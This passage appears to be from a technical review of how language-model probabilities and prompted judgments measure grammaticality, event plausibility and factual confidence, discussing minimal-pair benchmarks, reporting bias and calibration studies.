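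MORCELA's two parameters are fitted to human ratings, so its correlations show how well a model's probabilities can predict acceptability after that fitting. SLOR needs no ratings, which partly explains why researchers still use it. *Graded strength of comparative illusions is explained by Bayesian inference* (2025), a study of sentences like "More people have been to Russia than I have", used SLOR as a statistical control, with probabilities from GPT-2 and an OPT model. Tjuatja and colleagues' results suggest that a fixed correction like SLOR's is too strong for OPT models and understates how closely large models match human judgments.

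### Messages and errors

Length and rare words cannot fully explain the low probability of Chomsky's sentence, which has five fairly ordinary words but an odd meaning. In *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, Hu and colleagues include meaning in their account of where string probabilities come from. A writer starts with a message and puts it into words, usually following the rules of grammar but occasionally making an error. A model that predicts such text well will give each string a probability that depends on how likely the message is and how likely any error is.

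Let P(m) be the probability that someone wants to express message m, and let e be the chance of an error in wording it. Hu and colleagues assume that each message has only one grammatical wording. They treat the choice between "Sam gave presents to the children" and "Sam gave the children presents" as part of the message. A grammatical sentence appears when someone has the message and makes no error:

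P(good) ≈ (1 − e) × P(m)

An error can take K different forms, which the account treats as equally likely. The probability of one particular ungrammatical version is therefore

P(bad) ≈ (e / K) × P(m)

Dividing the first line by the second cancels P(m). Since e is small, 1 − e is close to one, and the difference between the log probabilities is

log P(good) − log P(bad) ≈ log(K / e)

If writers make an error in one sentence out of a hundred (e = 0.01) and there are ten possible errors (K = 10), the good sentence is K / e = 1,000 times as probable as the bad one, a difference of 6.9 in natural logarithms. The ratio is the same whether the message is about buying milk or about colorless ideas. Each further error divides the probability by another 1,000, so "Furiously sleep ideas green colorless", which is several errors away from Chomsky's sentence, should be far less probable.

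When two sentences express different messages, the probabilities of those messages no longer cancel. Hu and colleagues compare "Cordelia went to the store herself" with "He went to the store herself". People write about someone called "he" far more often than about someone called Cordelia. Suppose the second sentence's message is 10,000 times as likely as the first's. This adds 9.2 to the second sentence's log probability, while the grammatical error subtracts 6.9, so the ungrammatical sentence is ten times as probable as the grammatical one. A model that assigns it a higher probability could still have learned which pronoun goes with "he".

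Even a one-letter difference can change a sentence's message. Hu and colleagues combine "the" or "a", "moon" or "moons" and "emerge" or "emerges" into eight strings, three of them grammatical: "The moon emerges", "A moon emerges" and "The moons emerge". GPT-2 gives the grammatical "The moons emerge" a lower probability than the ungrammatical "The moon emerge". The ungrammatical string is one error away from both "The moons emerge" and "The moon emerges". The second message is much more common, because Earth has one moon, and presumably accounts for most of the ungrammatical string's probability.

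Hu and colleagues count seven minimal pairs among the eight strings, including this one. A benchmark builder could easily include it and record a grammatical failure. Their derivation excludes such cases by assuming that the same error could not have produced the bad sentence from a much likelier message. Someone has to check that assumption for each pair by asking what a reader would think the bad sentence was meant to say.

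The derivation also assumes that the chance of an error does not vary much between messages. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may fail for complicated sentences, such as those with three nested clauses. People who would never write "The keys is" sometimes write "The keys to the cabinet is", so a model of real text should show a narrower margin between the correct and incorrect versions of the second sentence, even if it has learned the rule.

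### Three predictions

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs, roughly three quarters in English and the rest in Chinese. They used two base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama-3-70B.

The account first predicts that the two sentences in a pair should have correlated log probabilities, because they share a message. Hu and colleagues found a strong correlation in every set of pairs, and it generally weakened as the sentences became less similar in meaning. They measured similarity in meaning with a separate model that represents sentences as points in space, with similar meanings close together.

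This result is easy to explain in other ways. Sentences in a pair share nearly all their words, so even a model based only on word frequencies would score both high or both low. Less similar pairs also tend to share fewer words. The correlation does show that models don't give every ungrammatical string about the same tiny probability, but few people would expect them to.

The second, more demanding prediction is that differences in log probability within pairs should correlate with differences in people's ratings. If the message contributes equally to the log probability of both sentences in a pair, the difference between them should reflect how serious the error is, and so should the difference in ratings. Hu and colleagues tested this on English pairs from linguistics articles and Chinese pairs from a syntax textbook, after removing pairs whose wording differed too much. They found the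 correlation in both languages.

Hu and colleagues also expected this correlation to be weaker in pairs that matched less closely in meaning. It was in English, but the Chinese results showed no clear pattern. They suggest several possible reasons, including a poorer measure of meaning for Chinese. The Chinese set was also small. It had 213 pairs before filtering, and dividing the rest into ten groups by similarity left only about 16 in each, too few for a dependable correlation.

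The third prediction, Chomsky's, is that grammatical and ungrammatical sentences may overlap heavily in probability when they do not come in matched pairs, because differences between messages can outweigh the effect of errors. To test this, Hu and colleagues pooled the sentences in each of five English collections and calculated how often a randomly drawn grammatical sentence scores higher than a randomly drawn ungrammatical one. This measure, the area under the curve (AUC), is 0.5 if the scores do no better than chance and 1 if some cut-off separates the two groups perfectly.

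Total log probability, log probability per token, SLOR and two other corrections all had AUCs of 0.75 or lower. The two scores that divide by length did best, so differences in length cause some of the overlap between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. When the same models compared the two sentences of each minimal pair, they were correct about 80% of the time.

### Should one threshold be enough?

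Leivada and colleagues argue that if a model's probabilities reflect grammaticality, some threshold should separate grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. The best threshold they found for the davinci models classified only 58% to 60% of the sentences correctly.

Hu and colleagues reply that their account predicts this, even for a model with flawless grammar. For example, suppose each error lowers a sentence's log probability by exactly 6.9, so that the model gets every matched pair right, and the log probabilities of messages follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The AUC would then be 0.69, and the best threshold would classify about 64% of single sentences correctly. These numbers are invented, but a standard deviation of 10 is not extreme for whole sentences, and the result is close to what both groups found.

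The reply therefore shows that we can't conclude a model lacks grammar just because it fails the threshold. A model can know the rules and still fail, because the test also measures how likely people are to express the sentence's meaning.

This account does not show that any particular model knows the rules. A model that had learned little grammar would also fail the threshold test. The account guarantees an AUC above 0.5 when the sentences come from well-matched pairs, but it sets no minimum for a competent model, so almost any poor result is compatible with it. Hu and colleagues also do not measure the probabilities of the messages, and part of the overlap they found may come from gaps in the models' grammar. Similarly, some of the roughly 20% of minimal pairs that the models got wrong may be badly controlled, like the moons example, and others may involve rules that the models have not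 learned.

The reply also doesn't explain how people judge a sentence without a matched counterpart. Hu and colleagues argue that a fair test has to suit the system it is testing, and that language models learn to predict strings, not to judge them. That is a reason to prefer minimal pairs when measuring a model's knowledge, but it doesn't refute Leivada and colleagues' observation about the difference between people and models, at least as far as probabilities are concerned. A model might still represent grammaticality separately from meaning somewhere in its network. Researchers investigate this with small classifiers called probes, which a later section covers.

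Hu and colleagues are puzzled that models almost always write grammatical sentences, yet give so many ungrammatical ones a higher probability than grammatical ones. Their account partly explains this. A model with e at 0.01 would write a grammatical sentence 99 times out of 100. The remaining 1% of the probability is spread over a vast number of ungrammatical strings, but the few that garble a very common message can still be more probable than a grammatical sentence about something unusual.

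### Rare words in minimal pairs

If the message affects the probability of both sentences in a minimal pair equally, replacing common words with rare ones should make both less probable without changing which one the model prefers. White and Arase tested this with FreqBLiMP, which rebuilds all 67 BLiMP paradigms three times, with common, rare and very rare words. Each version has 1,000 pairs per paradigm. Only the nouns, verbs and adjectives change in frequency, while names and function words, such as "the" and "by", stay equally common.

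| Version | Occurrences per million words | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | About 3 to 300 | Andrea isn't avoided by Irene. | Andrea isn't responded by Irene. |
| Rare | About 0.25 to 1.6 | All fitters are lauded by most laymen. | All fitters are toiled by most laymen. |
| Very rare | About 0.02 to 0.16 | These enterprisers were lugged by the gasman. | These enterprisers were lolled by the gasman. |

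BLiMP's original vocabulary was too small for this, so White and Arase added words from dictionaries and databases, labeled with the properties that the templates rely on. They chose verbs by hand for constructions that only certain verbs allow. In a few paradigms, they could not find enough verbs of the right frequency and used the nearest available, so the comparison is less exact there.

The acceptable sentences became steadily less probable as their words became rarer. From the most common words to the rarest, the average log probability per word fell by 2.58. In natural logarithms, that makes each word about 13 times less probable, and a six-word sentence about five million times less. Accuracy on the pairs, scored by total log probability, barely moved:

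| Base model | Common words | Very rare words | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.1% | 77.5% | −0.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 78.5% | 77.7% | −0.8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75.9% | 74.5% | −1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 77.3% | 75.7% | −1.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.7% | 73.9% | −1.9 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 78.3% | 76.4% | −1.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 78.6% | 76.0% | −2.6 |

The average margin between the two sentences changed by no more than 0.24 in any of these models. This is good evidence that minimal pairs control for word frequency about as well as their users had hoped. It also suggests that the models' grammatical preferences do not depend on the particular words being common in their training data. Larger models were not consistently more robust. The larger Llama lost less than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen and Gemma models lost more than their smaller versions.

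The average loss was small, but results differed by type of grammar. In the median paradigm, accuracy rose by 0.4 points for word forms, such as agreement, but fell by 2.7 points for syntax and 2.8 for semantics. The largest losses were in contrasts that depend on facts about individual words. For example, "were lolled by the gasman" is wrong because "loll" takes no object, and "a bhikkhuni edifies herself" is right because a bhikkhuni is a Buddhist nun. A model that fails such a pair may have learned the rule for passives or reflexives but not the fact about the word.

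White and Arase also scored the pairs with a grammatical framing and with yes/no questions. A later section covers this comparison along with the effects of model size and tuning.

### Several wordings for one answer

Hu and colleagues assume that each message has one grammatical wording. This does little harm in a minimal pair, because the researcher has fixed the wording of both sentences. It causes problems when researchers use probabilities to score answers to questions, where meaning matters more than wording. The model divides probability among all the correct wordings, so the one being scored may get very little. Holtzman and colleagues named this problem *surface form competition* in 2021.

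Suppose a model is asked "Where does a family keep its milk cold?" and gives "fridge" a probability of 0.5, "refrigerator" 0.3, "garage" 0.004 and "icebox" 0.001. The model puts more than 80% of its probability on the right appliance. But if a multiple-choice test offers only "icebox" and "garage", a researcher who compares the two probabilities will mark the model wrong. Adding up the probabilities of all the correct wordings would solve this, but for most questions nobody can list them all.

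Holtzman and colleagues instead proposed dividing each answer's probability after the question by its probability after a short neutral text, such as "The answer is". If "icebox" has a probability of 0.000001 after the neutral text and "garage" has 0.0001, the question makes "icebox" 1,000 times as likely and "garage" only 40 times as likely, so the corrected score favors "icebox", the right answer. SLOR uses the same comparison. Hu and colleagues show that it equals the average, over a sentence's words, of how much the preceding context raises each word's log probability above the log of its overall frequency.

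The correction depends on a neutral text that the researcher has to choose, and it can overrate an odd answer that the question makes only slightly more likely. A prompt that lists the options and asks for a letter avoids the competition between wordings, because "A" stands for the icebox no matter what else people call it. When an answer can be worded in many ways, a prompted judgment can therefore be right where a simple probability readout is wrong, even if the model has the knowledge and both methods use it.

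## Judging whether described events are plausible

"The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" are both grammatical and use the same words. Judging which is more plausible requires knowledge of the world, so a model that ranks the first higher seems to have learned something about teachers and laptops as well as about English.

The account of string probability in the previous section shows what a readout measures here. When both sentences are grammatical, the chance of an error cancels out, which leaves only the probabilities of the two messages, m₁ and m₂:

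log P(plausible) − log P(implausible) ≈ log P(m₁) − log P(m₂)

A good grammatical minimal pair does the opposite and cancels out the messages.

### Impossible events and unlikely ones

Kauf, Ivanova and colleagues (2022), in *Event knowledge in large language models*, tested five models that had learned only to predict text: BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2, GPT-J and MPT with 30 billion parameters. Most of their sentence pairs swap the two participants in an event. The swap usually makes the event impossible if one participant is a thing, but if both are alive, as in "The nanny tutored the boy", it only makes the event unlikely. The DTFit pairs, which Hu and Levy also used for their plausible-word task, change the verb's object instead. People rated every sentence's plausibility from 1 to 7, and the sentence labeled plausible in each pair had to have the higher average rating.

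| Number of pairs | Implausible sentence | Average of five models | MPT | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | The laptop bought the teacher. | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 395 (DTFit) | The actor won the battle. | 89% | 93% | 99% |
| 38 | The criminal is arresting the cop. | 85% | 89% | 100% |
| 129 | The boy tutored the nanny. | 78% | 84% | 95% |

The models nearly always favored possible events over impossible ones but were less reliable at favoring likely events over unlikely ones. Some of this is due to unclear items. For example, people rated "The dentist assisted the orderly", which the benchmark labels implausible, as more plausible than the reverse. But the models also did worse on pairs like the one about the cop than on those about laptops, even though people found the two kinds almost equally clear-cut. The sample was small, however, at 38 pairs.

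Kauf and colleagues suggest that models can reject impossible events by learning restrictions on verbs. For example, "buy" requires a buyer that is alive, and writers rarely break this rule. A model could learn this rule as a fact about the word without knowing much about buying.

Models' success with impossible events also depends on the words in the sentences. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) varied whether an event was possible separately from how closely its words related to the context. Under some conditions, all their models, including Llama 3 and Gemma 2, did worse than chance. The models gave "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" a higher probability than the same sentence ending in "explorer". Only the explorer could conceivably write a parking ticket, but brakes have more to do with cars. Swapped pairs hide this weakness because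 both sentences contain the same words.

### Likely events need not be likely sentences

People seldom write down what everyone already knows. Text therefore overreports unusual events and leaves out obvious ones, a pattern called *reporting bias*, which Gordon and Van Durme described in 2013. For sentences that report real events, the probability of a message depends on two things:

P(m) ∝ P(the event happens) × P(someone writes about it, given that it happens)

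Suppose nannies tutor boys 50 times as often as boys tutor nannies, but people are 100 times as likely to write about a boy tutoring his nanny when it happens. A sentence about a boy tutoring his nanny would then be twice as probable as one about a nanny tutoring a boy. If a model predicted text perfectly, comparing the probabilities it gives the two sentences would pick the wrong event as more plausible, even if the model also represented which event is more common. Rewording the sentences would not help, because the bias comes from what people choose to write about.

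Kauf and colleagues think reporting bias may explain the gap in their results. Writers exaggerate how common unlikely events are, while impossible events hardly appear in text. This is a conjecture, because they did not compare how often the events happen with how often people report them. They also suggest that models may confuse who did what to whom when both participants are people.

Training on images may not avoid the problem, because people write the captions and can leave out things in the photograph that seem too obvious to mention. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026), a study of models that combine images and text, attributes some of these models' failures at basic reasoning to reporting bias in captions. Its results suggest that adding data or parameters alone does not fix these failures, although the trend could change at much larger scales. Instructing caption writers to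 include the relevant information looked more promising.

Researchers can use a prompt to ask a model about the world instead of about text. A model trained on text stating that bananas are usually yellow could use this fact to answer, even if "green banana" is more common than "yellow banana" in its training data. Prompted judgments could therefore be better than internal probabilities for judging plausibility, if models answer well enough.

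### Asking small models about plausibility

Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024), in *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, compared the two methods on the laptop, nanny and DTFit pairs. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Mistral, Falcon and MPT, each with about 7 billion parameters. These are the accuracies of the readouts:

| Model | Laptop pairs, base | Laptop pairs, tuned | DTFit, base | DTFit, tuned | Nanny pairs, base | Nanny pairs, tuned |
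|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 95% | 93% | 91% | 93% | 82% | 73% |
| Falcon | 97% | 94% | 92% | 91% | 79% | 74% |
| MPT | 93% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 71% | 71% |

Tuning made little difference to most of the readouts. The largest drop was 9 points, for Mistral on the nanny pairs.

The prompts did much worse. There were four of them, none with worked examples, and Falcon and MPT performed at chance on all four. Mistral's results on the nanny pairs varied widely with the wording:

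| Method | Base | Tuned | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readout | 82% | 73% | 50% |
| Forced choice: which sentence is more plausible? | 63% | 84% | 50% |
| Yes/no judgment, with a definition of "plausible" | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rating from 1 to 7 | 46% | 61% | 43% |
| Yes/no judgment without a definition | 14% | 46% | 25% |

The guessing rates differ because of the scoring. Ratings count as correct only if the plausible sentence gets the higher number, so ties count as misses, and random ratings would succeed 43% of the time. In the last row, the model has to judge both sentences of a pair correctly, so a model that always replied "yes" would score zero. Bhatt and Ivanova also found a bias toward "yes" on questions about everyday knowledge.

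The models' failures when prompted are poor evidence that they lack knowledge of events, since their probabilities favored the plausible sentence in most pairs. Probabilities were generally more accurate than prompted answers, but the tuned Mistral model was an exception. Its forced-choice judgments were 11 points more accurate than its string probabilities, so they cannot simply have been reports of those probabilities.

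Tuning may have made Mistral's string probabilities a less accurate measure of its knowledge of events without reducing that knowledge. The tuned model's forced-choice score of 84% is close to the base model's probability readout of 82%. Kauf and colleagues also found that much of the readouts' decline after tuning came from active-voice sentences, such as "The nanny tutored the boy". The passive versions describe the same events, so a loss of knowledge should have affected both about equally.

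### When context makes an odd event plausible

"The girl had a little beak" is odd by itself but sensible after "The girl dressed up as a canary for Halloween." In a second experiment, Kauf and colleagues used 100 items of this kind from a study of human readers to test whether the six models' probabilities respond to context. They scored the key word ("beak") and the whole sentence separately. The ranges cover all six models:

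| A model passes if | Key word | Whole sentence |
|---|---|---|
| It favors "The bird had a little beak" over "The girl had a little beak" without context | 90–98% | 90–94% |
| The sentence about the girl is more probable after the costume than without context | 93–95% | 92–100% |
| The sentence about the girl is more probable after the costume than after "Anna was definitely a very cute child" | 90–99% | 76–84% |

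The whole-sentence scores are lower in the last test because of the words after "beak", which are "and a bright yellow tail". Once a model has read the surprising word "beak", it adjusts its predictions, and the rest of the sentence is sometimes more probable after the irrelevant context than after the costume context. This partly cancels the correct preference at "beak". Words after the verb can have the same effect in a test of agreement.

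The models could have scored well on the key word without understanding the costume. Only the helpful context mentions a canary, so a model that just linked canaries with beaks would also pass this item. A stricter test would use an irrelevant context that also mentions a canary, such as one in which the girl feeds it.

When Kauf and colleagues asked the models whether each sentence made sense, most base models strongly favored one answer. The tuned models followed the general pattern of people's answers, but they accepted nonsensical sentences too often and gave too little weight to a costume that would explain an otherwise odd sentence. The probabilities that the models assigned to the key word matched people's responses more closely than the models' answers did.

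### The same sentence in two contexts

Ivanova, Sathe and colleagues (2024), in *Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK)*, built context into every item of a much larger benchmark. Each of its 4,374 items has two contexts and two target sentences. In one, a piano is in front of Ali, and Ali turns left (C₁) or right (C₂). The targets are "The piano is right of Ali" (T₁) and "The piano is left of Ali" (T₂). A model gets half a point for each of these comparisons:

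log P(T₁ | C₁) > log P(T₁ | C₂)

log P(T₂ | C₂) > log P(T₂ | C₁)

Each comparison uses the same target twice, so the target's length, its word frequencies and how often people write it in general cancel out. This removes part of the reporting bias, but some may remain because writers seldom follow a context with a sentence that states its obvious consequence.

Ivanova and colleagues tested 20 open models with between 1.3 and 70 billion parameters. The best readout, from the tuned version of Falcon with 40 billion parameters, scored 80%, while people scored 95%. The results varied greatly between the eleven domains of knowledge. In this table, sample names and objects fill the benchmark's templates:

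| Domain | A context and its matching target | Average model | Best model | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social interactions | Ali is being rude towards Chao. Ali is insulting Chao. | 86% | 95% | 100% |
| Social properties | Ali can be depended upon. Ali is trustworthy. | 84% | 91% | 100% |
| Material dynamics | Ali's item is a shirt. Ali can fold it. | 82% | 89% | 91% |
| Social relations | Ali pays salary to Chao. Ali is Chao's boss. | 76% | 86% | 99% |
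| Quantitative properties | Ali needs more rice. Ali has not enough rice. | 73% | 82% | 99% |
| Physical dynamics | The speck on the ball is rotating. The ball is rolling. | 71% | 92% | 83% |
| Agent properties | Ali likes the desk less than the crate. Ali prefers the crate to the desk. | 68% | 78% | 98% |
| Physical interactions | Ali dropped the ball. The ball is moving toward the ground. | 67% | 76% | 91% |
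| Material properties | Ali can see through the jar. The jar is transparent. | 67% | 76% | 92% |
| Physical relations | The crate occupies more space than the ball. The crate is bigger than the ball. | 63% | 72% | 89% |
| Spatial relations | The crate is to the left of the ball. The ball is to the right of the crate. | 62% | 75% | 96% |

Models did best on social knowledge and worst on spatial relations. Reporting bias could explain part of this pattern, since people discuss insults more often than the relative positions of objects. But the domains also differ in sentence length and in how the contexts contrast. Ivanova and colleagues found that such features also affected accuracy, but the differences between domains remained after controlling for them.

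Swapping the names and objects in a template changed phi-2's score by more than 7 points, although it should not matter. The models also tended to do better where a crude comparison of word associations did better, which was not true of people. Some of the readouts' success may therefore come from associations between words rather than reasoning about the scene.

Ivanova and colleagues also tested two prompts, each with two worked examples. In one, the model rated from 1 to 5 how much sense the context and target made together. In the other, it was given both contexts and one target, and chose the context that fitted better. The readout did better than the prompts in nearly all cases, and the gap was wider for smaller models.

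The written ratings were especially poor. Models often gave every item the same number, which still earned half a point per item. When the researchers stopped giving credit for ties, Llama-3-70B fell to 59% and MPT-7B to 2%. The stricter rule penalizes coarse ratings as well as missing knowledge, but it barely affects readouts, which hardly ever tie. Averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities, would have made the comparison fairer.

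### Larger and newer models

These experiments establish the readout's advantage for small models and for base models, but not for large models with modern instruction tuning. The largest model in the EWoK tests, Llama-3-70B, was a base model. Ivanova and colleagues also wanted people and models to see identical prompts, so they left out tuned models that require a special prompt format. These include many chat models, which are the most likely to do well when prompted.

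More recent evidence is indirect. *CxMP*, a benchmark by Oba and Sugawara (2026), borrows EWoK's format to test whether models understand what a sentence implies. For example, after "N1 bought N2 a gift", where N1 and N2 stand for people, a model should favor "The one who received the gift is N2" over "The one who received the gift is N1". Llama-3.1 models with 70 billion parameters, scored by average log probability per token, still struggled with some of the benchmark's nine constructions. GPT-5, which the researchers could test only by prompting, interpreted most of them correctly.

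Because the two methods used different models, this does not show that prompting now outperforms readouts. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, since a chat version of it generated the test sentences. Prompting the Llama models on the same items would separate the effect of the method from that of the model.

*Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) compares both methods on a different question of meaning, how emphasis changes what a sentence claims. For example, "Ana only gave BOB a book" rules out other recipients, while "Ana only gave Bob a BOOK" rules out other gifts. String probabilities beat prompts in the smaller models, but in some cases prompts did significantly better. One possible explanation given in the study is that sentences with marked emphasis are unusual as text, which can distort their string probabilities. In a prompt, the sentence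 is part of the input, so it no longer matters how unlikely the model would be to write it.

The same reasoning should apply to obvious events, which people rarely describe. After someone drops a ball, for example, a capable model could still judge "The ball is moving toward the ground" to be plausible. A good way to test this would be to prompt a large instruction-tuned model on EWoK and compare its judgments with its own readout in each domain. If reporting bias is making the readout less accurate, prompting should help most in domains where people tend to leave the obvious unsaid.

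## Judging whether an answer is true

Any particular grammatical error is fairly rare in text because such errors take many forms, but a false belief can be common because many people can hold it. Suppose writers answered "What is the capital of Australia?" with "Sydney" more often than with "Canberra". A model that predicted their text perfectly would give "Sydney" the higher probability, even if it had also learned from encyclopedias that the capital is Canberra.

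Unlike the sentences in a grammatical minimal pair, the two answers express different messages, so comparing their probabilities does not cancel out the effect of the message. Probability is therefore not a neutral measure of which facts a model knows. It is still quite informative, because people answer most factual questions correctly, but researchers have had to ask how far to trust it and whether prompting the model for a judgment works better.

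### Four measures of confidence

Suppose a model answers "Sydney". A researcher can measure its confidence in that answer in at least four ways, and papers do not always distinguish between them. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Measure | How the researcher gets it | Value for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | Read the probability of "Sydney" after the question | 0.45 |
| P(True) | Show the model the question and "Sydney", ask whether the answer is true, and read the probability of "True" | 0.20 |
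| Stated confidence | Ask the model how likely its answer is to be right | 90% |
| Agreement | Ask the question ten times and count the replies that name Sydney | 60% |

*Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022) already separated the first three values. All four could come from the same model, because each depends on a different prompt or a different part of the output. This model would usually reject "Sydney" if asked whether that answer was true, yet it states 90% confidence in it.

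The answer probability is the closest of the four to a probability readout, although the model has to be given a question. It covers only one wording of the answer. If the model also gives "It's Sydney" a probability of 0.15, it will name Sydney about six times in ten. Agreement counts both wordings, so it avoids the surface form competition described earlier. Agreement also requires no access to token probabilities, so it works with closed models. P(True) and stated confidence are prompted judgments, although P(True) is read from a token probability.

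### Calibration

A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers it gives with 70% confidence, 70% should be correct. The usual measure of the mismatch is the *expected calibration error* (ECE). The researcher sorts answers into groups by confidence, often ten of them, and computes

ECE = sum over groups of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

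Suppose a model gives 100 answers with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right, and 100 with a confidence of 0.6, of which 60 are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so the ECE is 0.1. If the model had instead reported 0.65 every time, its ECE would be zero, because 130 of the 200 answers are right, but its confidence would no longer help to tell which answers to doubt.

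Researchers therefore also report the area under the curve, which an earlier section used for grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. It is called AUROC here to distinguish it from a different measure below. In this section, AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. The model that always reported 0.65 would score 0.5, the same as guessing.

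### P(True) in base models

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, which reports experiments at Anthropic on base models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They first gave the models multiple-choice questions with lettered options. The largest models assigned well-calibrated probabilities to the letters, provided the options were listed before the models answered.

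They then had the models answer questions on trivia, arithmetic, mathematics and programming, and asked them whether each answer was true or false. Answers to which the largest model gave a P(True) above 0.5 were far more likely to be right than its answers overall. Without worked examples, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 0.5. Adding examples to the prompt improved its calibration more than its AUROC. Apparently, the models could already tell many of their right answers from wrong ones, and the examples helped them express the difference as a probability.

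Models were worse at judging their own answers than those of smaller models. A model's wrong answer is by definition one to which it assigned enough probability to generate it. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them improved its judgments, especially when the answers were short. The samples give the model some indication of how much its answers agree.

### What further training does to probabilities

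Base models owe their calibration to the way they learn. Suppose that 70% of the text a model learns from continues a question with answer A and the rest with answer B, and let p be the probability the model gives to A. Pretraining rewards the model for the log probability of the actual text, so on average it maximizes

0.7 × log p + 0.3 × log(1 − p)

This is highest when p is 0.7. Reinforcement learning rewards the model for the replies it writes. If A earns a reward of 1 in 70% of cases and B in the other 30%, the average reward is

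0.7 × p + 0.3 × (1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p

This is highest when p is 1, so the model does best by always answering A. Its probability then no longer reflects the 30% chance that A is wrong.

The type of training should therefore matter. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) tests this with three versions of Mistral-7B. The base model and a version with supervised fine-tuning, which uses the same kind of objective as pretraining, were better calibrated than a version trained further to favor preferred replies over rejected ones.

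In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families. They measured the probabilities the models assigned to the option letters on MMLU questions. The tuned models, used in their normal chat format, were more accurate on average than the base models (73% against 68%), but their average ECE was higher (0.22 against 0.06). Most of the increase in ECE came from the tuning and a small part from the chat format.

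Tuning does not necessarily destroy the information in the probabilities. Kadavath and colleagues also tested models trained with reinforcement learning, and divided their token scores by 2.5 before applying the softmax. This "temperature" adjustment, which turns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 into about 0.76 and 0.24, largely repaired the calibration in three tests. It cannot change which of two tokens is more probable. So if training only exaggerates a model's preferences, comparing a minimal pair will still give the right result, because a grammatical readout depends only on which probability is higher, while calibration depends on their size.

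### Asking chat models how sure they are

This difference helps explain a result that seems to contradict the work on grammar. In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) tested five chat models on trivia questions (TriviaQA), science exam questions (SciQ) and 817 questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The models' stated confidence was usually better calibrated than their probabilities.

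Their result is often cited as a win over token probabilities, but most of the models did not provide any. Tian and colleagues estimated the probability of an answer from ten samples, so their main comparison is with agreement. These are the ECEs when each model gave one guess along with its confidence:

| Model | TriviaQA, agreement | TriviaQA, stated | SciQ, agreement | SciQ, stated | TruthfulQA, agreement | TruthfulQA, stated |
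|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.140 | 0.068 | 0.256 | 0.234 | 0.451 | 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 | 0.024 | 0.219 | 0.201 | 0.445 | 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 | 0.049 | 0.216 | 0.265 | 0.432 | 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 | 0.072 | 0.181 | 0.204 | 0.409 | 0.345 |
| Llama-2-70B-Chat | 0.151 | 0.071 | 0.266 | 0.196 | 0.405 | 0.386 |

Stated confidence had the lower error in 12 of the 15 comparisons. Asking for four guesses with a probability for each often lowered it further, and cut GPT-4's error on SciQ from 0.201 to 0.056.

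However, stated confidence was not clearly better than agreement at picking out the right answers. Tian and colleagues measured this by how accurate a model remains when it answers only the questions it is most confident about, with 1 as the best score. GPT-4 scored 0.950 with agreement and 0.937 with stated confidence on TriviaQA, and 0.820 and 0.843 respectively on SciQ. Asking the model for its confidence helped mostly by giving numbers closer to its actual accuracy. Hu and Levy's grammar tests did not measure that, so the two findings are compatible.

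### Endorsing one's own answers

Calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy. A researcher can also check whether a model's judgments are consistent with its answers, regardless of whether the answers are correct. In September 2023, for example, ChatGPT answered "15" when asked for 7 + 8, but replied "False" when asked whether 7 + 8 = 15 was true or false.

In *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models*, Li, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) measured how often this happens. They call the model a generator when it writes an answer and a validator when it judges one. A validator that always replied "correct" would agree with every answer, so in some tasks they asked the generator for a wrong answer as often as a right one. In others, the validator chose between two texts in random order. Guessing would give 50% consistency.

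GPT-4 was consistent 75.8% of the time on average, ranging from 95.3% on trivia questions to 52.0% on a task that required writing in the voice of a given persona. In one example of that task, the model had to write about the benefits of the Second Amendment as an advocate for gun control. The generator wrote that the right to bear arms is critical, and the validator sensibly attributed the text to an advocate for the Second Amendment. The generator was at fault here, but low consistency alone does not show which side failed. Nor does high consistency show that either side is right, since a model can wrongly answer "Sydney" and then endorse that answer.

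Li and colleagues also trained Alpaca-30B, an open model, on its own answers and judgments, using only the cases where the two agreed. Consistency rose from 60% to 93%, and both the answers and the judgments improved, although the training used no information about which answers were right.

Rodriguez, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *RankAlign*, set a stricter standard. They ask whether a model's willingness to endorse an answer rises and falls with its willingness to write it, across all candidate answers. For each answer they compute

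generator score = log [ P(answer) / (1 − P(answer)) ]

validator score = log [ P(Yes) / P(No) ]

and correlate the two. P(answer) is the probability of the answer's first token. One of their tasks uses fragments like "A poodle is a kind of" and questions about whether a poodle is a mammal. Gemma-2-2B, a small base model, had a correlation of 0.76 on this task. Much of that came from the difference between true and false answers, which both scores reflect. Among the true answers alone the correlation was 0.55, and among the false ones 0.45. For correct answers to trivia questions it was only 0.19.

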